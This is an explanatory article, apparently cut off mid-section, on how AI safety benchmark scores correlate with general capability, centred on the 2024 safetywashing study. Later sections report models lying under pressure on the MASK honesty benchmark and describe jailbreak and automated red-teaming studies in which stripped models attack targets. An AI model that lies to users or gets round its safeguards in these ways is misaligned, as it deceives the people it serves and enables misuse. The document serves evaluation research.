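# Correlations among AI safety evaluation scores and with general capability

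## Safety scores, capability scores and how their correlation is measured

A safety evaluation tests how safely an AI model behaves or how much harm it could enable. Developers run many of these tests before releasing a model and publish the results together, and outside auditors and risk modellers rely on the full set. Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks (called items) with a rule for scoring the answers. Several research groups have compared many models' results on many benchmarks to measure how closely safety scores correlate with each other and with general ability at knowledge and reasoning tasks.

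Correlations between safety scores matter because of how people combine the scores. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. If its writers count five passed evaluations as five separate pieces of evidence, they assume that each test had its own chance of catching an unsafe model. But if one underlying property of the model determines all five results, the first pass provides nearly all the information and the other four mostly repeat it. A risk modeller who multiplies together five small probabilities of missing a danger makes the same assumption. Its strict form is conditional independence, which means that the test results are unrelated once one knows whether the model is safe. Correlations between scores are evidence about whether this condition holds, but they are not enough on their own to establish whether it does.

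### What the scores count

Refusal benchmarks consist of requests that a model should refuse, such as one for step-by-step instructions for breaking into a neighbour's email account. HarmBench, a widely used set, contains several hundred behaviours that violate laws or norms. A second language model, called an LLM judge, reads each answer and decides whether the model complied. Testers often add a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round the model's training to refuse. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the Center for AI Safety, combined HarmBench requests with a collection of 1,405 jailbreak templates that people had written and used in practice. The safety score is the share of attacks that fail, so a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get full marks.

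The truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA has 817 questions on which people commonly hold false beliefs. An example in this style is "What happens to somebody who cracks their knuckles a lot?" A common false answer is that they get arthritis, when in fact nothing much happens. In one version of the benchmark, the model picks from a list of answers. In another, it writes a sentence or two for an LLM judge to grade. A model can do well on this version by answering "I have no comment", which is never false, so Ren and colleagues also computed a score that discounts uninformative answers.

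A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. In a test of sycophancy, a user might say he has opposed gun control all his life and then ask for the model's opinion of it. The tester counts how often the model's answer agrees with the user's view. MACHIAVELLI, another propensity benchmark, has the model play text adventure games by choosing each move from a list, and measures the power-seeking and harm in those choices.

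Hazardous-knowledge benchmarks measure what a model could contribute to an attack, so a higher score indicates greater risk. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. A question could be which of four software flaws lets an attacker run code on someone else's server.

Researchers reverse some safety scores before comparing them. A high raw score means more danger on WMDP but less on TruthfulQA, so a correlation of 0.8 with capability would mean that more capable models tend to be more dangerous by the first measure and safer by the second. Ren and colleagues therefore count failed attacks instead of successful ones, and lower a model's WMDP score as its accuracy rises, so that a higher score always means a safer model. Reversing a score changes the sign of its correlation with capability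 but not the strength of that correlation.

A score labelled "hazardous knowledge" can partly measure how often a model refuses to answer. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) counted a refusal to answer a WMDP question as a wrong answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the paper's 1,000 questions. On a scale where higher means safer, each refusal raises the model's score, whether or not the model had the knowledge.

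### The table behind the studies

All of this research starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The set of models in the rows is the model panel. A small version, with invented numbers and every safety column turned so that higher means safer, looks like this:

| Model | Capability score | Harmful requests refused (%) | True answers (%) | Sycophantic answers avoided (%) | Hazardous-knowledge questions missed (%) |
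|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 81 | 71 | 60 | 28 |
| B | 3.1 | 62 | 74 | 72 | 33 |
| C | 1.5 | 90 | 66 | 55 | 41 |
| D | 0.4 | 70 | 52 | 78 | 47 |
| E | -2.0 | 88 | 58 | 70 | 55 |
| F | -4.6 | 77 | 45 | 74 | 68 |

The capability score summarizes a model's general ability in one number. Ren and colleagues calculate theirs as a weighted sum of results on twelve knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Scores for their 26 chat models range from -7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. These scores only compare the 26 models with one another, and zero is roughly their average.

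Desai and colleagues used a much wider table of 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They dropped eight benchmarks before computing any correlations. On four, the best model beat the median by less than 5% of the scale, so the order of the models meant little. On the other four, scores seemed to depend on whether a model wrote its answer in the expected format. One of these, a set of simple story puzzles called bAbI, came with an instruction to reply in a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 items needed two words, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

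A finer version of the table has one column per item, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It shows whether two models with the same total answered the same questions correctly.

### Rank correlation by hand

The usual measure of agreement between two columns of scores is Spearman's rank correlation (rho, ρ), which uses only the order of the scores. This suits benchmarks because a five-point gap on one test has no fixed relation to a five-point gap on another.

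Take the capability score and the true answers in the table. The capability ranks of models A to F are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, with 1 for the highest. Their ranks for true answers are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6. For each model, subtract one rank from the other to get a difference d, and square it. The squares are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 4. The formula, for n models without ties, is

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

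With six models the denominator is 6 × 35 = 210, so rho is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. Rho would be 1 if the two orders were identical, because the squared rank differences would sum to zero, and −1 if one order were the reverse of the other. When models tie, each gets the average of the ranks they share, and one computes an ordinary correlation on the ranks instead of using this formula.

The same calculation on the other columns gives correlations with capability of about -0.09 for refusal, -0.49 for avoiding sycophancy and exactly -1 for hazardous knowledge. These figures are invented, but the spread is realistic. Scores labelled "safety" can rise with capability, fall with it or be largely unrelated to it. A benchmark's correlation with the capability score is called its capabilities correlation.

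As a reference point for a large correlation, Ren and colleagues note that people's scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, correlate at 0.815. Their capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.675 on average. They treat correlations below 0.40 as low, but that cutoff is a convention, and other fields use different ones.

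A high correlation in a small panel can arise by chance. If truthfulness were unrelated to capability, the 720 possible orders of six models would be equally likely, and 12 of them would match the capability order at least as well as this one does. A rho of 0.89 or more would therefore occur by chance once in 60 tries on average, which is not very rare for someone checking dozens of benchmarks. Real panels are larger, but models from one developer often share data and methods, so ten related models provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Desai and colleagues account for this by resampling whole model families, rather than single models, to calculate their margins of error.

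Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences between scores. In the example, models A and B swap places over a difference of three percentage points, and D and E over six, but the formula gives both swaps the same weight. A benchmark on which every model scores between 90% and 91% can still have a rho near 1. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, which is how much the safety score changes as capability rises.

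### Taking capability out

Two safety scores may agree with each other only because both follow capability. Partial correlation is the standard way to check. It estimates how much agreement remains between two scores after adjusting for a third variable. Call the correlation between the two safety scores a, and their correlations with capability b and c. Then

partial correlation = (a − b × c) / √((1 − b²) × (1 − c²))

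Suppose the two safety scores correlate strongly, at 0.70, and each correlates at 0.80 with capability. If capability were the only link between them, we would expect them to correlate at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The partial correlation, which controls for capability, is (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17. Among models of equal capability, the score on one test would therefore only weakly predict the score on the other.

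Adjusting for capability can also raise a correlation. Suppose two safety scores are uncorrelated, but one correlates with capability at 0.60 and the other at -0.60. The formula then gives 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56. The two scores are related when capability is held constant, but their opposite correlations with capability hid this. This could happen with safety benchmarks, since scores on some improve with capability and scores on others get worse.

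If the capability score is a noisy or narrow measure of ability, a partial correlation that controls for it leaves in some of ability's influence, which then looks like a separate link between the safety tests. A small partial correlation also does not prove that capability caused the original correlation, because controlling for capability also removes the influence of anything else that rises with it, such as newer training methods.

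### Factors, convergence and discrimination

In that example, capability was a column in the table. Often there is no column for what the scores have in common, so researchers have to infer a hidden variable, called a factor. If each pair of three refusal tests correlates at 0.64, one explanation is that the tests share only a single hidden property, which correlates at 0.80 with each of them. Factor analysis works backwards in this way from a whole table of correlations to the few hidden variables that would reproduce it. Item response theory is a related method that estimates a hidden trait for each model from its individual right and wrong answers. Neither method identifies what the hidden variable represents. Researchers need other evidence to argue whether the property behind the three refusal tests is good judgement about harm or just reluctance to answer.

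In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out how to conduct that sort of argument. Suppose a school measures shyness and diligence in its pupils, each by questionnaire and by teachers' ratings. The two measures of shyness should agree with each other (convergence) and agree less with the measures of diligence (discrimination). If the shyness questionnaire agrees more with the diligence questionnaire than with the teachers' ratings of shyness, the scores reflect how pupils fill in questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske wanted every trait measured by every method, so that researchers could separate the influence of the trait from that of the method.

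AI benchmarks were not designed this way, and few if any are validated well enough to serve as a standard for the rest. Desai and colleagues therefore compare groups of benchmarks. They sorted the 39 safety benchmarks into seven concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy, and asked whether benchmarks within a concept rank the models more similarly than benchmarks from different concepts do. Weak agreement within a concept could mean that one or more of the benchmarks are faulty, or that their makers may have meant different things by the same word. The result also depends on how the benchmarks are sorted. For example, Desai and colleagues put WMDP under "unsafe behavior" together with a sycophancy test, though there is no strong reason to expect a model's knowledge of virology to correlate with its tendency to flatter.

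Safety scores could correlate for several reasons. The most obvious is general capability, since a model that reads and reasons better will do better on any test with right answers. Tests of differently named properties may also share a scoring method, such as multiple choice or an LLM judge. A model that readily refuses requests, harmful or not, will score higher on refusal tests and lower on tests that reward answering harmless questions. Shared training can change many scores at once, particularly when developers prepare their models for the kinds of test whose results are commonly published. A model that recognises when it is being tested may behave well on every test and differently afterwards.

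## How far 2024 safety benchmarks tracked general capability

General capability is the easiest of these causes to check, since a researcher only needs a capability score to compare with each safety score. Ren and colleagues made that comparison in 2024 for several dozen safety scores. They were worried about "safetywashing", a word that echoes "greenwashing" and means presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. For example, a company that trains a larger model on more text will usually see its TruthfulQA score go up, and it can then announce progress on safety although it did nothing for safety in particular.

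### From twelve benchmarks to one capability score

Ren and colleagues analysed 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models. A base model is trained only to continue text. Its developer turns it into a chat model by training it further on conversations, often including examples of refusing harmful requests. All the models came from eight developers and are open for anyone to download. Eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of a single model, Qwen-1.5, so the chat sample contains fewer than 26 independent cases.

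The twelve capability benchmarks include MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems set in words) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible ending for a short description). Some benchmarks spread the models out much more than others. Ren and colleagues therefore first rescale each benchmark's column of results to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

z(i, j) = (result of model i on benchmark j − mean of column j) / standard deviation of column j

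They then look for twelve weights, one per benchmark, that make the weighted sums of these z values differ as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise one could increase the spread without limit by making every weight larger. This set of weights is the first principal component, and the weighted sum is the capability score:

capability score(i) = w₁ × z(i, 1) + w₂ × z(i, 2) + … + w₁₂ × z(i, 12)

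If the weights were equal, each would be 1/√12, or about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above the mean on all twelve benchmarks would score about 3.5. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, so it was roughly 1.3 standard deviations above the average chat model on a typical benchmark. A safety benchmark's capabilities correlation is the rank correlation between these capability scores and the models' scores on that safety benchmark.

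A plain average of the twelve results would have been simpler. A reader, shash42, asked about this in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Co-author adamk replied that the principal component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models better, but that an average would probably lead to very similar conclusions. However, rescaling each benchmark's scores makes all the benchmarks separate the models equally, so the extra weight goes to those that agree best with the other eleven.

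As a second check, Ren and colleagues replaced the capability score with the amount of computation used to train each model. If no figure had been published, they estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. By this rule, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train. They had figures for 21 of the 26 chat models.

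Training compute can be known without testing a model. If a safety score correlates with compute, the correlation is therefore unlikely to come only from features the safety and capability benchmarks share, such as a multiple-choice format, unless models also get better at the format itself as they grow. But compute and capability are hardly separate explanations, since they correlated at 0.965 among the base models.

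### Why a single capability factor appears

The first principal component accounts for 71% of the variation in the chat models' twelve sets of results, and 78% for the base models. If the benchmarks had nothing to do with each other, then in a large panel no set of weights could account for much more than a twelfth, or 8%. The high share follows directly from the correlations between the benchmarks. When b benchmarks all correlate with each other at r,

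share of the first component = (1 + (b − 1) × r) / b

With twelve benchmarks and an average correlation of 0.675, this comes to 0.70, very close to the 71% that Ren and colleagues found. Their figure therefore mostly restates that the capability benchmarks correlate with each other, and is not separate evidence.

The benchmark scores probably correlate because of scale. A larger model trained on more text tends to do better at medical questions, arithmetic and story endings together. Ren and colleagues take the close relation between benchmark results and scale as a sign that most benchmarks measure a similar underlying factor.

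Capability benchmark scores also correlate with each other in newer models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared 15 or 17 capability benchmarks (its write-up gives both numbers) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, such as a mathematics test and a coding test.

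*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models' results on ten current benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, correlated most strongly with this factor, with a loading of 0.94. Ren and colleagues included GPQA among the safety benchmarks they tested because researchers had been using it in safety work.

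The size of the general factor depends partly on which models are compared. One benchmark in Epoch AI's collection has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Rankings of models from a single year can differ more between benchmarks. Some abilities also correlate only weakly with the general factor. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models pattern puzzles as images, the results correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks.

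### Which safety scores rose with capability

Using the measures described earlier, Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. They treat correlations below 0.40 as low. The table shows the main results, with scores reversed where necessary so that higher always means safer.

| Group | Benchmark | Capability, chat models | Training compute, chat models | Capability, base models |
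|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.62 | – |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, picking from a list | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| | QuALITY | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Older adversarial text | ANLI | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | -0.37 | -0.18 | 0.31 |
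| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | 0.03 | -0.32 |
| | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Jailbreak resistance | Human-written templates | -0.31 | -0.15 | -0.79 |
| | TAP | -0.43 | -0.23 | -0.79 |
| | GCG | -0.28 | -0.09 | -0.62 |
| Propensities | MACHIAVELLI | -0.50 | -0.32 | -0.48 |
| | Sycophancy | -0.67 | -0.67 | -0.66 |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | Biology | -0.88 | -0.91 | -0.93 |
| | Chemistry | -0.81 | -0.83 | -0.91 |
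| | Computer security | -0.86 | -0.86 | -0.88 |

Most of the benchmarks with high correlations have right answers that a better-informed or more careful reader would find. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises what most people would consider wrong in everyday situations. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, using items that people wrote to fool the language models of several years earlier. QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, and GPQA appear in a safety study because they are used in research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people could supervise systems that know more than they do. That research needs hard questions, but a model's score on them measures only how many it can answer.

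MT-Bench uses an LLM judge to score a model's replies in 80 short conversations, while Chatbot Arena asks people to vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies. Developers describe success on such tests as alignment with human preferences. Since people prefer correct and useful replies, more capable models tend to score higher.

WMDP is also a knowledge test, and it correlates with general capability as strongly as the other knowledge tests do. Its correlations are negative only because models score higher on it when they know less. Ren and colleagues reject the idea that more capable models are safer overall, because models that gain knowledge lose misconceptions but also learn more virology.

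More capable models were better at identifying wrongdoing on ETHICS but did worse on the two propensity tests. They agreed with the user's stated opinions more often and behaved worse in MACHIAVELLI's text adventures. Ren and colleagues suggest that moral knowledge may improve with capability while moral behaviour does not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each new benchmark's correlation with capability.

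These figures can be used to estimate how safety scores correlate with each other. If capability were the only link between ETHICS and TruthfulQA, they would correlate at about 0.82 × 0.81, or 0.66. By the same reasoning, avoiding sycophancy and lacking knowledge of dangerous biology would correlate at about 0.59, although they have little to do with each other. ETHICS and WMDP's biology questions would correlate at about -0.72. A suite of these tests would therefore contain some results that largely repeat each other and others that reliably conflict, all because of how capable the models are. The product rule is only approximate for rank correlations, and Ren and colleagues report how each benchmark correlates with capability and compute, but not how the safety benchmarks correlate with each other.

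### How much a benchmark's name predicts

ANLI and jailbreak tests are both described as measures of adversarial robustness, but only ANLI scores rose with general capability. People had argued about many of these relationships before anyone measured them, and there were plausible arguments on both sides. A truly intelligent system might never fall for a crude trick, in which case resistance to attack would come with capability. But attacks might instead exploit rare weak points that intelligence does not protect. Ren and colleagues conclude that such arguments are poor predictors and that researchers need to measure each benchmark.

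Bias benchmarks also varied in how closely they tracked capability. Scores on BBQ's ambiguous questions had a low correlation with it. These questions ask, for example, which of two people was forgetful when the text gives no clue, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. Scores on another set of BBQ questions, where the text does contain the answer and the test is closer to one of reading and reasoning, correlated with capability at 0.77. Winogender, which tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns, reached 0.76. BBQ includes the answerable questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety measure for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues cite this as an example of safetywashing despite clear instructions for using the benchmark.

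A benchmark's correlation with general capability can depend on how its answers are scored. When chat models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, the share of true answers had a correlation of 0.33 with capability. The correlation was 0.73 for the score that discounts uninformative answers, since a model needs knowledge to give an answer that is both true and informative.

The low correlations should be read cautiously because the panel has only 26 models. If a benchmark had no relation to capability, chance would produce a correlation above 0.39 or below -0.39 about one time in twenty, and more often when many of the models are close relatives. All three bias results in the table fall between those values, and two of them have opposite signs in chat and base models. Of the three jailbreak results for chat models, only the one for TAP, in which an attacking language model writes and revises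 the jailbreaks, falls outside that range, and only slightly. The jailbreak results are good evidence that resistance did not rise strongly with capability in 2024, but weak evidence that it fell.

Correlation also doesn't measure how much a benchmark's scores change with capability. MACHIAVELLI's correlation of -0.50 comes from models whose scores hardly differ. Ren and colleagues use the slope to measure this change, but the Alignment Forum commenter nostalgebraist pointed out that, once the correlation is known, the slope only adds how widely the benchmark scores vary, and that reporting this variation directly would be clearer. The co-author adamk agreed. If scores vary little between weak and strong models, a developer cannot improve its score much by making its model more capable, and the effect of a targeted safety method will usually be easy to see. But the variation may also be small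 because the benchmark distinguishes poorly between models.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration illustrates exactly how capability gets into a safety score. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Users can then tell which answers to double-check. Ren and colleagues scored the chat models' confidence on MMLU with two standard error measures, the Brier score and root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, and reversed both so that higher is better. The correlation with accuracy on the same questions was 0.955 for the Brier score and 0.20 for RMS calibration error.

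In its simplest form, the Brier score takes the difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then squares it and averages over all the questions. Suppose that whenever a model gives its answer with confidence c, it is right with probability p. Its average squared difference is

p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c²

Multiplying this out and rearranging gives

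(p − c)² + p × (1 − p)

The first part is the squared gap between confidence and the actual success rate. RMS calibration error is the square root of the average of this part alone. The second part, the refinement term, does not contain c. It is zero if the model is always right and peaks at 0.25 if the model is right half the time.

A model that is 70% confident in every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, so the calibration term of its Brier score is zero and its total score is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. A stronger but overconfident model that is 99% confident in every answer and gets 90% right has a Brier score of 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.10. Lower is better, so the overconfident model gets the better Brier score despite its worse calibration. RMS calibration error ranks the two in the opposite order, at 0 for the calibrated model and 0.09 for the overconfident one.

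The Brier score works well for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, because the model's accuracy stays about the same, but it is misleading for comparing models of very different accuracy. Ren and colleagues also found that, in image classifiers, accuracy correlated strongly with the Brier score (0.985) but only weakly with RMS calibration error (0.15).

RMS calibration error was less independent of accuracy on other question sets. For chat models it correlated at 0.39 with accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and at 0.48 on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. The second figure is above the cutoff that Ren and colleagues use for a low correlation. Dropping the refinement term also means that the measure misses how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is 95% confident on half the questions and 45% confident on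 the other half, and is right exactly that often, has the same 70% accuracy and perfect calibration as the modest model. But its confidence helps a user find the doubtful answers, while the modest model's confidence is the same for every answer. The refinement term would have rewarded this difference, with 0.15 for the second model against 0.21 for the modest one, where lower is better.

Vision researchers had already tried to separate safety from ability in this way by measuring effective robustness, a model's accuracy on altered or unusual images beyond what its accuracy on ordinary images would predict. Raw accuracy on such images can be almost redundant with ordinary accuracy. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the two on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Resistance to small, deliberately calculated changes to an image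 correlated at -0.42. Ren and colleagues note that early research on corrupted images also used measures that controlled for capability, but later work gradually returned to measures that track it. They therefore doubt that guidance on how to use a benchmark is enough, and want the score itself to control for capability.

### Release dates and safety training

These correlations do not establish causation. On the Alignment Forum, shash42 suggested as an alternative explanation that newer models are more capable and that developers have probably also given them more safety training, because safety research had advanced. The two kinds of score would then rise together even if neither influenced the other. If developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's negative correlation could become positive. A benchmark's maker could also deliberately lower its correlation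 by choosing a panel with more safety-trained models.

The co-author adamk accepted that the correlations do not show an intrinsic or causal connection. They depend on the models and capability benchmarks used, and the paper did not claim that they would persist in more capable models or in models trained with new safety techniques. An earlier draft put more emphasis on comparing only models trained with the same mix of techniques, which adamk thought was the most sensible way to use the method.

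The base models allow a partial test of the objection. They had no chat or refusal training, so if that training produced the correlations, the correlations should be missing from the last column of the table. For the knowledge tests they are nearly as strong as in chat models, or stronger, and for sycophancy they are almost identical. The models in this panel also all came out within about a year of each other and differ mainly in size, from half a billion to 180 billion parameters. Later training and newness therefore cannot explain much of the correlation for ETHICS, TruthfulQA or WMDP. However, Ren and colleagues did not compute partial correlations that hold release date constant, and the objection would be more serious in a panel that covers many years.

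On the human-written templates, jailbreak resistance had a correlation with capability of -0.79 in base models and -0.31 in chat models. Base models have not learnt to refuse, so the more able ones presumably just give better answers to harmful requests. Once developers train models to refuse, the result depends much more on that training, which varies between developers. Capability therefore predicts refusal scores from this panel much less well than it predicts knowledge scores.

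### What a high or low correlation means for a benchmark

One can accept all these figures and still object to the conclusion. Truthfulness is still a safety property even if more capable models are more truthful. A hospital that uses a chatbot benefits from fewer false answers, whatever caused the improvement.

Ren and colleagues do not dispute this. They argue that if a property will improve anyway as models grow, safety researchers can do more good by working on properties that will not. They compare this to computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods which make good use of growing computing power tend to overtake methods that do not. adamk and colleagues say the ideal is to find training techniques that make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability. A high correlation would then be a good sign about the models, but it would make the benchmark less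 useful as a target for research.

They also limit the criticism to benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise. Diagnostic benchmarks are used to check whether a model has reached some level of capability. Pre-release evaluations often serve this purpose, so a high correlation with capability is no reason to leave them out. But someone who already knows a model's results on MMLU and similar tests can predict its rank on ETHICS or WMDP fairly well, so those results add comparatively little.

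A high correlation may also mean that a benchmark does not measure the property it is named after. People who worry about dishonest AI mostly mean a system that gives false answers despite having the correct information. A test of common misconceptions mainly measures whether the model has that information. Ren and colleagues describe this as the jangle fallacy, the belief that two things must differ because they have different names. How far it applies to truthfulness is less certain than the 0.81 correlation suggests, since later work has found a truthfulness factor separate from general capability.

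Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that assigned random scores would have a capabilities correlation near zero. So could one that nearly every model passes, because the few remaining differences would be mostly noise. Most models scored around 100% on MoralChoice, a test of moral decisions, so its correlations with capability (0.47 in chat models and 0.26 in base models) provide little information about the models' morals.

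Ren and colleagues therefore recommend that makers of new safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with general capability and aim to keep it low. They want developers to claim safety progress only when safety improves more than it would from capability growth alone, and they want everyone to recalculate the correlations as training methods change. They also suggest three causes of safetywashing, which they argue for but do not measure: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants.

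All the correlations describe models from 2023 and 2024, and the panel did not include the strongest models of that time. When Ren and colleagues added GPT-4o to a version of the capability score, it scored clearly higher than every open model. adamk and colleagues expected the correlations to change. TruthfulQA had seemed less closely tied to scale in weaker models than it was by 2024, and the researchers thought that avoiding sycophancy could likewise begin to improve with capability.

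## Honesty, resistance to attack and misconduct compared with capability in newer models

Several newer tests are designed to separate what a model knows from how it behaves. Their results differ across honesty, resistance to attack and misconduct. A few researchers have also gone beyond correlation by altering a model's safety training and checking which scores change.

### Lying as opposed to being wrong

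A TruthfulQA score does not show whether a model that gives a false answer is mistaken or lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as the 2024 safetywashing paper, introduced a test that distinguishes the two. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The testers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral wording, and add two indirect questions if the question has a yes-or-no answer. If the replies agree, the testers treat the answer as the model's belief.

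A separate prompt then gives the model a reason to say something else, for instance by asking for a press statement when the truth is inconvenient. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in the benchmark, including requests to invent statistics and to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. An LLM judge identifies the answer each reply commits to, and a program compares the results. A model is accurate if its belief matches the truth, and it lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples on which the model lies. The researchers' hand labels matched the automatic result on 86.4% of 150 examples.

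Across 27 models from five families, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are true) and -0.60 with honesty (whether it avoids lying). If compute were the only link between the two scores, their correlation would be about 0.87 × -0.60, or -0.52, so tests of accuracy and honesty would tend to rank models in opposite orders. Yet developers have often presented truthfulness results as evidence of honesty.

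Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. Ren and colleagues do not count a lie when a model has no consistent belief, so a model with fewer consistent beliefs can get a higher honesty score. Suppose that two models each lie in 40% of the cases where they hold a belief, but the weaker model holds one on 60% of the examples and the stronger on 90%. The weaker model then scores 76% on honesty and the stronger 64%, only because the weaker one holds fewer beliefs. Counting lies only among examples where the model has a belief would remove this effect. Evasive answers don't count as lies either, so a model that often avoids the question also gets a higher honesty score.

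Ignorance is less likely to explain the differences among strong models. Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. GPT-4.5 Preview is about ten times the size of GPT-4o but lied almost as often, on 43.5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that high honesty scores probably come from developers' design choices and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). They also made models somewhat more honest by adjusting the models' internal representations, without increasing scale.

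### Resistance to human attackers

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found only a weak relationship between models' capability and their resistance to misuse. The Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared models' scores on GPQA with their resistance to a fixed set of attacks and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that a line fitted to the GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. The equivalent correlation is √0.097, or about 0.31, with more capable models resisting slightly better.

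The attacks came from a public competition that the Institute sponsored in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the same competition and reports the same weak relationship, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated workplaces, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models. With about that many models, unrelated scores would show a correlation of at least 0.31, positive or negative, roughly one time in five.

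Comparisons between some models show that resistance to attack is only loosely connected to capability. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but differed substantially in resistance, while GPT-4.5 was not much more resistant than GPT-4o despite its size. Reasoning for longer before answering made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant but hardly helped o3-mini.

The measured differences between models also depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. With one attempt per forbidden behaviour, the models produced 20% to 60% of the behaviours. After 10 to 100 attempts, most models had produced nearly all of them. A ranking based on single attempts therefore reflects how quickly a model fails more than whether it eventually will.

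The UK AI Security Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to developers' effort and spending. In a test of requests for help with biological misuse, its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to defeat those of another released six months later. They also found that the same model could be far harder to attack on biology than on other subjects. A developer's decision to defend one subject more heavily can explain this difference, but general capability cannot, because the model is the same. The Institute adds that a more capable system may be easier to attack if the weaker model monitoring it cannot follow the conversation.

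### The gap between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found a much closer relationship when language models did the attacking. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that the models would agree to attack, then tested them against 29 targets, from Llama 3.2 1B to OpenAI's o3, for a total of more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts to get an answer to each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench.

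Attackers were more successful the higher they scored on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, with a rank correlation above 0.84. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's MMLU-Pro score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 0.62, then fell quickly once the target's score was higher. A fitted curve accounted for 83% of the variation between targets, but only after the researchers excluded four early Llama models that resisted attacks far better than expected from their capability.

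The researchers also modelled each target separately, so that differences in safety training between targets would not distort the effect of the capability gap:

logit(success rate) = α + β × gap

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

Here logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The value of α sets how often an attacker as capable as the target succeeds, which depends on the target's safety training, and β sets how strongly the success rate depends on the capability gap. Suppose β is 1 and an equally capable attacker succeeds half the time. An attacker with a score of 0.62 has odds of 0.62/0.38 = 1.63, and a target with a score of 0.80 has odds of 4. The odds of a successful attack are then 1.63/4 = 0.41, a success rate of about 29%.

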